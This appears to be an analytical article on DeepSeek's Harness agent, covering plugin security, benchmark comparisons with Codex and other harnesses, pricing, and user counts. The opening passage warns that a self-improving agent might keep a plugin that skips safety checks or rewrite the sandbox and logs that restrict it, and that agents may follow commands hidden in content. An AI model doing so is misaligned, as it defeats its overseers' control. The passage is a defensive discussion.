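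PluginRSI has its own plugin format, written in Python, and does not run on Harness. It borrows only DeepSeek's slogan, "Everything is a plugin." But its method would suit Harness well, since Yifan Shi and colleagues wrote about Cordis with self-modifying agents in mind. They expect such agents to change themselves with little or no human oversight.

A system that keeps whatever raises its score will keep a plugin that skips a slow safety check if the plugin helps it complete more tasks, unless the score also measures safety. In Harness, the sandbox, the loop and the session log are all replaceable, so an agent with enough access could change the parts that restrict and record it. Anyone who runs such an agent should keep the restrictions, and a second copy of the log, outside the process the agent can modify.

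### DeepSeek's advice

DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* acknowledges many of these risks, including that an agent may follow commands hidden in content even when they conflict with its task. The most effective measure it lists is using a virtual machine or container. A malicious plugin in a well-configured virtual machine cannot read a tax return on the main computer, but it can read the project files and API key inside the virtual machine and send them out unless the user also restricts network access.

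This advice suits programmers better than the office workers DeepSeek now wants to attract. Someone who installed the desktop app to write a weekly report is unlikely to set up a virtual machine first. The policy also tells users to avoid giving the agent confidential information, but a report based on a company's project notes will often contain some.

Human approval and the policy's advice to split complex work into smaller steps help against an agent's mistakes, but not against code that acts by itself inside Harness. People also tire of approval requests. Rashidi describes a review of 290 reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Harness's two presets offer much the same choice.

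The policy advises users to install only plugins that come from trusted sources and have been reviewed, along with everything they depend on. It does not specify who should review them. Most users cannot judge the code themselves, and the same page links to the unreviewed community collection on GitHub. The planned marketplace could fill this gap if DeepSeek checks updates as well as first releases. Until it opens, the safest choice for someone who cannot read code is to install very few plugins, and none on a computer that holds important passwords or keys.

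## How well does Harness perform in tests?

With the same model, Harness usually solves about as many test tasks as OpenAI's Codex and uses fewer tokens. Both results depend heavily on the model and the kind of task.

### Separating the model from the harness

A test usually records only whether an agent's repair works, so it measures the model and the harness together. If the agent fails to repair label.ts, the model may have misread the error message, or the harness may have sent the model only part of it.

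Researchers separate the effects of the model and the harness by changing one at a time. They can run the same model on the same tasks in Harness and in Codex, or run two models on the same tasks in Harness. Any difference in the scores then comes from whatever changed or from chance. Testing every model in every harness is most informative, because it also shows whether a harness suits some models better than others. Even then, the scores don't show which part of a harness made the difference, because each harness has its own instructions, tools and rules for managing context.

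### Harness and Codex with the same model

The most direct comparison comes from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*. They ran version 0.2.0-rc.1 of Harness and version 0.142.5 of Codex, and told the agents in both to save tokens. They also built modified versions of the two programs. The unmodified programs had these results:

| Test | Tasks | Model | Success in Harness | Success in Codex | Tokens per task in Harness | Tokens per task in Codex |
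|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 32 | probably DeepSeek Flash | 40.6% | 37.5% | 892,000 | 907,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | unclear | 55.6% | 77.8% | 1,586,000 | 3,427,000 |
| HumanEval | 98 | apparently Qwen | 71.4% | 90.8% | 96,300 | 66,700 |
| HumanEval | 98 | MiMo-v2.6-pro | 96.9% | 93.9% | 11,600 | 62,600 |
| MBPP | 257 | apparently Qwen | 90.3% | 91.8% | 54,000 | 129,600 |
| MBPP | 257 | MiMo-v2.6-pro | 97.7% | 96.5% | 6,200 | 47,600 |

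GAIA2 consists of assistant tasks in simulated apps, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python programs. Qwen and MiMo are models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Xiaomi, respectively.

On GAIA2, Harness effectively tied with the system it was compared with. Harness passed 13 of 32 tasks (40.62%) and the other system passed 12 (37.50%). Their token use differed by less than 2%.

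Codex solved 14 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks and Harness solved 10, a gap that could easily be chance with so few tasks. Codex used more than twice as many tokens in total, averaging about 4.4 million per solved task compared with 2.9 million for Harness. On these figures, someone who mainly needs the work done might prefer Codex, and someone who pays by the token might prefer Harness.

On HumanEval, whether Harness or Codex did better depended on the model. With Qwen, Harness solved 70 of the 98 tasks and Codex solved 89. With MiMo, Harness solved 95 and Codex solved 92. Testing with Qwen alone would have made Harness look much worse at writing short programs.

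A simple calculation shows how badly Qwen and Harness fit together. If models and harnesses affected the score independently, each combination would score:

model's average + harness's average − overall average

Qwen averaged 81.1% across the two harnesses, Harness averaged 84.2% across the two models, and all four results averaged 88.3%. The expected score for Qwen in Harness is therefore 81.1 + 84.2 − 88.3 = 77.0%. The actual score was 71.4%, and statisticians call the 5.6-point difference an interaction.

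Harness used fewer tokens than Codex in five of the six comparisons. The exception was again Qwen on HumanEval, where Harness made 9.7 requests to the model per task, compared with 5.4 for Codex. All the agents had instructions to save tokens, so people who don't give that instruction may use more.

Harness uses between 6,200 and almost 1.6 million tokens per task, partly because it resends the earlier text with every extra step. The average Harness user goes through 60 million tokens a day, enough for about 38 of the Terminal-Bench tasks or nearly 10,000 of the MBPP tasks with MiMo.

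Results on browser tasks vary just as much. On 546 tasks from the VisualWebArena test, a small Qwen model succeeded 5.3% of the time in Harness, using 495,000 tokens per task. In the baseline harness that Jiang and colleagues used, the same model succeeded 14.8% of the time, using 74,000 tokens per task. But on 480 short browser tasks, apparently with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Harness succeeded on 98.3% and Codex on 87.5%.

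### Skipping requests to the model

The modified versions make fewer requests to the model. An ordinary harness sends a request after every tool result, even when the next step is obvious. When repairing label.ts, the model had to call for the tests to be rerun after it changed the file, although it could have planned this when it wrote the change.

Jiang and colleagues let the model write several future actions at once, each with a condition, such as "if the file was saved, run the tests". Ordinary code checks each condition and, if it holds, runs the stored command without another request to the model. If the condition fails or the next step requires a new decision, the model takes over again.

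With Qwen on HumanEval, the modified Harness solved 84 tasks, compared with 70 for the original, and used 88% fewer tokens. It solved 22 tasks that the original failed and failed 8 that the original solved. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The modified Codex solved 89 tasks, the same number as the original, and used 30% fewer tokens.

The changes worked less well on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the modified Harness used 28% fewer tokens but solved 9 tasks instead of 10. The modified Codex used 68% fewer tokens but solved 10 instead of 14. On GAIA2, the modified Harness solved 15 tasks instead of 13 and used 16% fewer tokens.

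Stored actions probably account for only a small part of the large savings, because the modified versions also shorten the context and change how the agent finishes a task. In a separate experiment on the 257 MBPP tasks, the modified Harness used about 13,200 tokens per task with stored actions and about 16,200 without them, compared with 54,000 for the unmodified program. It also solved four more tasks without stored actions, though that difference could be due to chance.

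This suggests that Harness by default sends much more text than simple programming tasks need. Users could change this themselves, because the loop is a plugin and Jiang and colleagues have published their code.

### Nine models in five harnesses

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of nine models and five harnesses, including version 0.2.1-alpha.1 of Harness. In each of the 150 tasks, an agent sorted 36 to 60 short records, such as sentences from meeting summaries, into folders and subfolders. The score, out of 100, measured how closely the result matched the records' original organisation.

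Scores varied widely between models but barely between harnesses. The models' averages ranged from 55.1 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Across all nine models, the average was 65.1 in Harness, 64.6 in Codex and 65.9 in Pi, an open-source harness that narrowly came first.

These differences are close to those between repeated runs of the same setup. Ou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex three times with identical settings, and the three average scores differed by up to 0.4 points. Scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs.

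GPT-6.1 Sol in Harness had the highest score of the 45 combinations, 83.2. The model's lowest score in the five programs was 80.9, in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in Harness than in Pi, scoring 52.9 and 57.9 respectively.

GPT-5.6 Terra used 8.59 million tokens in Harness across all 150 tasks, averaging about 57,000 tokens and six requests per task. This is similar to the figure for Qwen on MBPP, although the tasks are very different.

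None of the nine models came from DeepSeek, and Ou and colleagues switched off memory and subagents in Harness. The tasks also only require an agent to list, read, search and move a few dozen short files, which any competent harness can support. A small effect on these tasks does not mean that the harness matters little in long or complicated work.

### Long tasks and failed runs

The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model when the context is long. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with four models and gave each combination four attempts at every task. In one of their tests, LOCA-Bench, an agent works through a very long context with many tools and has to leave an application's data in exactly the right state. Differences between harnesses explained 67% of the variation in average scores on this test, while differences between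 models explained only 9%. Another 23% came from how particular models and harnesses worked together.

For example, the Chinese model MiniMax M3 succeeded in 87% of its LOCA-Bench attempts in Codex but only 13% in Pi. A preview of DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded in 51% in Codex and 29% in Pi. It also used about 86% fewer tokens per attempt in Codex than in Pi. A harness that manages context badly can therefore cost more to run and still succeed less often.

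Harness was not one of the four. Zhang and colleagues tested an early version, 0.1.0rc6, only with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and used GPT-5.5 in Codex as a second point of reference. The table gives the average success over four attempts:

| Test | Tasks | V4 Pro in Harness | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, long repairs only | 45 | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 46.9% | 60.4% |
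| VitaBench | 400 | 54.1% | 46.6% |
| LOCA-Bench | 75 | 73.3% | 76.0% |

The SWE-bench tasks are bugs in real software that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to fix. VitaBench simulates customers who order deliveries or book travel. V4 Pro in Harness leads on VitaBench by too much for it to be chance, but its lead on SWE-bench could be chance. Both the model and the harness differ between the columns, so the table cannot show which harness is better.

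Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run ended properly. On Terminal-Bench 2, 37% of the runs in Harness ended abnormally, for instance because time ran out, compared with 28% in Codex. Failed attempts accounted for more than three quarters of the tokens V4 Pro used in Harness on this test, and a user would have paid for those tokens too.

All 180 SWE-bench runs in Harness ended properly, but 53 left the fault unrepaired. On Terminal-Bench 2, seven runs ended abnormally after completing the task. A harness developer who looked only at success rates could not tell whether the model had failed or whether time limits and error recovery needed work.

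### Building games in Unity

The best evidence on DeepSeek's models in different harnesses comes from *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its 77 tasks involve changing projects in Unity, a program for building games. An agent might have to create a firework or make a car's wheels behave realistically. It gets one attempt of up to an hour at each task, and earns partial credit for each hidden test the finished project passes.

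Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek's models in Harness, in the general coding agent OpenCode, and in Codely, a harness with special tools for Unity:

| Model | Harness | Codely | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 70.5% | 63.1% | not tested |
| V4 Flash | 65.0% | 61.7% | 38.7% |

Both models did best in Harness, even though it has no special tools for Unity. The advantage was largest on the hard tasks, where V4 Pro scored 48.3% in Harness and 31.7% in Codely.

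Some of Harness's advantage over OpenCode may come from V4 Flash working longer on each task. It spent an average of 31 minutes per task in Harness, at an estimated cost of $4.98, and 11 minutes in OpenCode, at $1.09. Keeping an agent working is useful if it would otherwise stop too early, but the user pays for the extra steps.

V4 Pro in Harness came fifth among the 32 combinations of models and coding harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex came first with 72.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with 71.8%. Each combination attempted each task only once, so a gap of two points is no reason to prefer one over another. The estimated costs per task differed far more, at $10.30 for V4 Pro, $24.88 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $49.81 for Claude Opus 5. Zhou and colleagues based these estimates on reference prices for input and output tokens. If they did not subtract discounts for cached text, actual bills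 would be considerably lower.

Agents in Harness made about 120 tool calls per task, over 50% more than the average for the nine harnesses. They also ran out of time in 21% of their runs, the highest rate of any harness, so V4 Pro might have scored higher with more time.

### Why a company's own scores are hard to compare

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models both in their maker's harness and in others, and six scored highest in their maker's. A company that tests its model only in its own harness therefore probably reports a better result than a customer would get in another one. The advantage is not universal, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored low in Codex on InfoOrgBench.

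Minimal mode, DeepSeek's two-tool setting for testing models, removes much of what a harness can contribute, but it still needs instructions, a format for tool calls and a rule for when to stop. DeepSeek can train its models to work well with exactly these.

If DeepSeek compared a score from Minimal mode with one that OpenAI obtained in Codex, both the model and the harness would differ, and the time limits, number of attempts and amount of reasoning might too. A fair comparison would run both models in both harnesses under the same limits. Scores from Minimal mode are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Standard mode gives the model many more tools.

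### Small samples and early versions

The tests do not show that Harness is generally better or worse than Codex. They provide better evidence that DeepSeek's own models work well in Harness, particularly in the Unity results, though those come from a single attempt at each task. The evidence that Harness uses fewer tokens than Codex is fairly consistent, but it comes from one research team and from agents that were told to save tokens.

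The results are uncertain in large part because the samples are small. If Harness solves 13 of 32 tasks, the usual margin of error is about plus or minus 17 percentage points. If it solves 70 of 98, the margin is about 9 points. Reliably detecting a three-point difference could take several thousand tasks.

Token counts also vary between experiments. In an earlier experiment on the same 257 MBPP tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that the unmodified Harness used 67,800 tokens per task and succeeded on 87.5% of tasks, compared with 54,000 tokens and 90.3% in the later one. Some settings may have changed between the two, but if one harness's token use can vary by a quarter, a difference of that size between harnesses should be treated with caution.

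The tested versions that are known, from 0.1.0rc6 to 0.2.1-alpha.1, were all previews, and DeepSeek was testing 0.2.2 by early November. A later version may manage context better or end fewer runs abnormally, but it may also have new faults. The tests also leave out much of what people now do with Harness. None measured how well it produces the reports, spreadsheets and slides on DeepSeek's product page, or how well it works with several community plugins installed.

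## How does it compare with Claude Code, Codex and Chinese rivals?

Users can change more of Harness than of Claude Code or Codex, and they pay for tokens instead of a subscription. But Harness is still a preview, and OpenAI's agents have several times as many users. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a user total for Claude Code. In China, Harness also competes with office agents from much larger companies, and at least one of these agents, Tencent's WorkBuddy, is probably more popular.

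### Licences, models and payment

| | Harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 for the command-line program; the desktop app and cloud service are proprietary |
| Models | DeepSeek's, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and many others, including local ones | Anthropic's; others through a compatible address | OpenAI's; others through a setting, including local ones |
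| What users can change | Almost everything, including the loop, through plugins | Skills, commands, hooks, specialised agents and outside tools | Much the same as Claude Code, plus the source code of the command-line program |
| Where it runs | Desktop app, browser interface, terminal | Desktop app, code editors, terminal, Anthropic's cloud | ChatGPT desktop app, code editors, terminal, OpenAI's cloud |
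| How users pay | Free software; the model provider charges for tokens | Subscription with usage limits, or tokens | Subscription with usage limits, or tokens |
| Stage | Preview; DeepSeek expects to break compatibility | Full release since May 2025 | Full release since October 2025 |

Much of Codex is open source, though many people describe Harness as open and its American competitors as closed. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence and lets anyone change the program and sell the result. Researchers relied on this to build a version of Codex that makes fewer requests to the model.

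Claude Code is closed source. Programmers have been able to read its code since it leaked in March, but the leak gave no one the right to copy or modify it. Anthropic has opened some related technology, most importantly the MCP standard, which Harness and Codex also use.

The products also overlap in the models they can run. Developers were running DeepSeek's V4 inside Claude Code before Harness existed, and researchers have tested Codex with models from Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax. The products differ in how much help users can expect with other companies' models. Harness also supports the Chinese providers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to Amplifying. Anthropic designs Claude Code for its own models, so someone who connects another company's model has to sort out any problems alone.

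A company that wants to keep everything on its own machines can combine Harness with a downloadable DeepSeek model. It could also use that model with the open part of Codex, so this freedom comes from the model at least as much as from the harness. Harness's parts are easier to replace than Codex's, which matters mainly to companies that build their own agents.

### What a month costs

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Pro plan and OpenAI's Plus plan each cost $20 a month in the United States, and each company's top individual plan cost $200. Subscribers know their bill in advance, but the company decides how much work a plan covers and can change that amount.

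OpenAI changed Codex's limits several times in July, when new users overloaded its servers. It reduced the available context from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, partly because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. But it also suspended the five-hour usage limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans and repeatedly reset customers' allowances, according to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). Hours after OpenAI announced its seven-millionth user, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%.

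Harness users pay for every step instead of drawing on an allowance that can run out. If nearly all the input came from the cache, the average user's 60 million tokens a day would cost about $7 to $84 over 22 working days at DeepSeek's prices, depending on the model and the time of day. Claude Enterprise users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

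These monthly bills are closer than the companies' token prices, but they don't show which product is cheaper for the same work. The Claude users may need far fewer tokens, and the Harness average includes programmers and probably some very heavy users. For someone who writes two reports a week, Harness with V4.1 Flash would almost certainly cost less than any subscription. A programmer who uses the full allowance of a $20 plan every week might pay more in Harness, particularly with V4-Pro at peak times.

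### Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work

For people who do not write software, the relevant comparison is with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, rather than Claude Code. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) made that comparison the day after the release, when Harness ran from a terminal. The comparison fits the desktop app better, since DeepSeek also aims the app at office workers.

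Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork reads files, operates other applications and carries out multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its release. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with Claude.ai, its chat service, so users can start with a simple question and turn it into a long task in the same conversation.

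OpenAI has moved in the same direction from a different starting point. On July 9 it moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and added ChatGPT Work, a mode for research, files and other office tasks. The boundary between Codex and ChatGPT Work is unclear because both can read files, use tools and work for a long time. 字母榜 found users asking which one to open.

Harness has avoided this confusion by offering a single program for both kinds of work. But it is separate from DeepSeek's chat app, while Anthropic and OpenAI can show their office agents to everyone who already uses their chat apps.

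### OpenAI's 40 million weekly users

OpenAI has published user figures often, but it changed what it was counting in the middle of the year:

| Date (2026) | Products | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Codex | about 600,000 a week |
| June 2 | Codex | more than 5 million a week |
| July 16 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | more than 9 million |
| Late August | Codex, or both products | 20 million a week |
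| Mid-October | Codex and ChatGPT Work | more than 40 million a week |

The starting figure comes from 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In June, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

After July, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people use Codex for programming. A long-standing ChatGPT customer who tries Work once may be counted the same as a programmer who runs Codex all day. 字母榜 complained at the time that OpenAI had not defined "active" or given the period, though 董 described the July numbers as weekly. The August figure is ambiguous too. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that the head of Codex gave it as Codex's figure, while CNBC obtained internal figures that showed about the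 same number for OpenAI's coding and office agents together. The latest total, for October, comes from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

虎嗅 reported in June that Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code in early 2026. If Codex had 600,000 then, Claude Code had more than 2.4 million. This indirect estimate is the best available, but it doesn't come from Anthropic and is very old for such a fast-growing market.

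Claude Code's revenue is a better guide to its growth, rising from an annualised $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to an August article by 虎嗅. Growth then slowed. The data company TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, while Codex grew by 20.8%. Harness grew by 259% in the four weeks to November 4, but high percentage growth is much easier from a small base.

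### Why daily, weekly and monthly users differ

DeepSeek's 1.54 million figure counts daily users and OpenAI's 40 million counts weekly users, so their ratio does not show how much more popular OpenAI's agents are. Someone who opens Codex only on Mondays counts as one weekly user, but the same habit in Harness adds only one seventh of a user to the daily average.

If D is the average number of daily users over a week, and each person who uses the product that week is active on k days on average, then the number of weekly users is:

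W = 7D / k

The value of k must lie between 1 and 7, but DeepSeek has not published it. If the 1.54 million is a weekly average, as it probably is, the possible results are:

| Average days of use per week | Weekly Harness users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 million |
| 2 | 5.4 million |
| 3 | 3.6 million |
| 5 | 2.2 million |
| 7 | 1.5 million |

Suppose an analyst assumes that people use Harness as an office tool, on all five working days, and reports 2.2 million weekly users. If people actually use it two days a week, the true number is 5.4 million, 2.5 times the analyst's figure.

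Even so, the formula caps Harness at about 10.8 million weekly users on the official API in early November, so OpenAI's two agents together had at least 3.7 times as many. If Harness users averaged five days of use a week, OpenAI's agents had almost 19 times as many. OpenAI is ahead whatever the average, but the size of its lead depends on it. This comparison can't show whether Codex alone is ahead, because OpenAI no longer reports its users separately.

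Monthly figures leave even more room for error, because the average user could be active on anywhere from 1 to 30 days. An average of 1.54 million daily users over a month could mean anywhere from 1.54 million to 46 million monthly users.

### Office agents in China

Only monthly figures are available for the main Chinese office agents. Zhang cites estimates for September by QuestMobile, a Chinese company that measures app use. The table converts them to daily users at two assumed ratios. The last column shows what share of an agent's monthly users would have to be active on an average day for it to match Harness's 1.54 million.

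| Agent | Monthly users, September | Daily users at 10% | Daily users at 50% | Share needed to match Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent WorkBuddy | 32.35 million | 3.2 million | 16.2 million | 5% |
| Baidu Dazi | 9.77 million | 0.98 million | 4.9 million | 16% |
| Alibaba Qwen Office | 7.91 million | 0.79 million | 4.0 million | 19% |
| ByteDance Doubao Work | 2.05 million | 0.20 million | 1.0 million | 75% |

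If 10% of each rival's monthly users opened its product on a typical day, Harness would rank second among the five products. At 50%, it would rank fourth. WorkBuddy is ahead in both cases and would fall behind Harness only if its share were below 5%, which would be very low for a work tool. Doubao Work is almost certainly behind Harness's November figure, because it would need three quarters of its monthly users each day to match it, and hardly any product has a share that high. The order of Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek can't be determined.

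However, the comparison favours Harness because its figure is from November and its rivals' are from September. DeepSeek counted 271,000 daily users in the last week of September, which Baidu's agent would match if less than 3% of its monthly users used it each day. Harness was therefore probably far behind the three largest agents in September, and its rivals may also have grown by November. The counts also differ in coverage, since DeepSeek's includes people outside China.

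Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all run popular workplace chat apps, where they can offer an agent to people already at work. DeepSeek has no such app. ByteDance's agent had the fewest users of the four even though the company owns Feishu, so an existing audience does not guarantee success. Tencent would benefit if DeepSeek overtook WorkBuddy, because it has invested about 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

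### Claude Code and Codex in China

DeepSeek faces less direct competition from Claude Code and Codex in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. OpenAI began blocking API requests from there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

The ban does not stop everyone. DeepSeek's job notices required product managers to know Claude Code and Codex in depth, which would make little sense if nobody in China could try them. Individuals presumably use resellers or connect through other countries, but a large company is less likely to base its daily work on tools it could suddenly lose.

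The restrictions apply more to the models than to the programs. A Chinese developer can download the open part of Codex and connect it to a Chinese model, and DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the format that Claude Code uses. A developer who uses DeepSeek's API through either program still pays DeepSeek for tokens but is not counted among Harness's daily users.

### Plugins against models

Bloomberg sees DeepSeek as challenging Anthropic and OpenAI with a range of applications built on open-source AI. On this view, DeepSeek now competes on more than the quality and price of its models, because each new plugin gives people another reason to choose Harness. DeepSeek's plugin figures show that outsiders are willing to build for Harness, but not that plugins keep users from leaving. To show that, DeepSeek would have to publish how many users stay from month to month, with and without plugins.

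Data from OpenRouter suggests that low prices are a simpler explanation. In early November, its customers used about eight times as many tokens on Chinese models as on American ones, and Chinese models had been ahead for 28 weeks in a row, Zhang reports. That lead began well before Harness came out, so plugins for Harness cannot explain it. The comparison exaggerates China's position, though, because companies that have settled on Claude or GPT usually buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and because tokens from American models generally cost more.

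The first argument for the American companies is their models. 虎嗅 argued in August that a convenient product and users' habits can strengthen a lead, but that a large enough gap between models can reverse it. Codex's growth in July fits this argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Codex grew from 6 million to 9 million users between July 12 and 16. But OpenAI had also merged Codex into ChatGPT and relaxed its limits, so the growth can't all be attributed to the new model.

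Anthropic's experience in the following months suggests the same. Its revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing by the company's standards and blamed a period when its models were weaker in practice relative to its rivals'. If customers reconsider Claude so quickly when they prefer another model, a collection of plugins may not keep people using Harness for long either.

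American companies have a clearer advantage in business customers. Anthropic reported 11,900 customers above $100,000 in its filing. If that means yearly spending, they together bring in at least $1.19 billion a year, more than the annualised $1 billion that DeepSeek reported in September for its whole business. Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). OpenAI's position is less certain, because 虎嗅 found no public data on how many of Codex's new users work for high-paying business customers.

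Government restrictions on DeepSeek strengthen this advantage abroad. Even an organisation that could run Harness with another provider may prefer a supplier its lawyers have already approved. In China, restrictions favour DeepSeek because Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to serve the market. DeepSeek appears not to have published how many Harness users live in China, so it is unclear how much of Harness's growth depends on customers its American rivals do not serve.

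Low cost is DeepSeek's best selling point with companies. 虎嗅 warned in June that unpredictable bills could push Codex customers toward open-source alternatives, and Harness is an obvious candidate. But DeepSeek raised its prices in August, while Anthropic wrote in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers care about the cost of a finished task, and a model with expensive tokens can still cost less if it needs fewer steps and fails less often.
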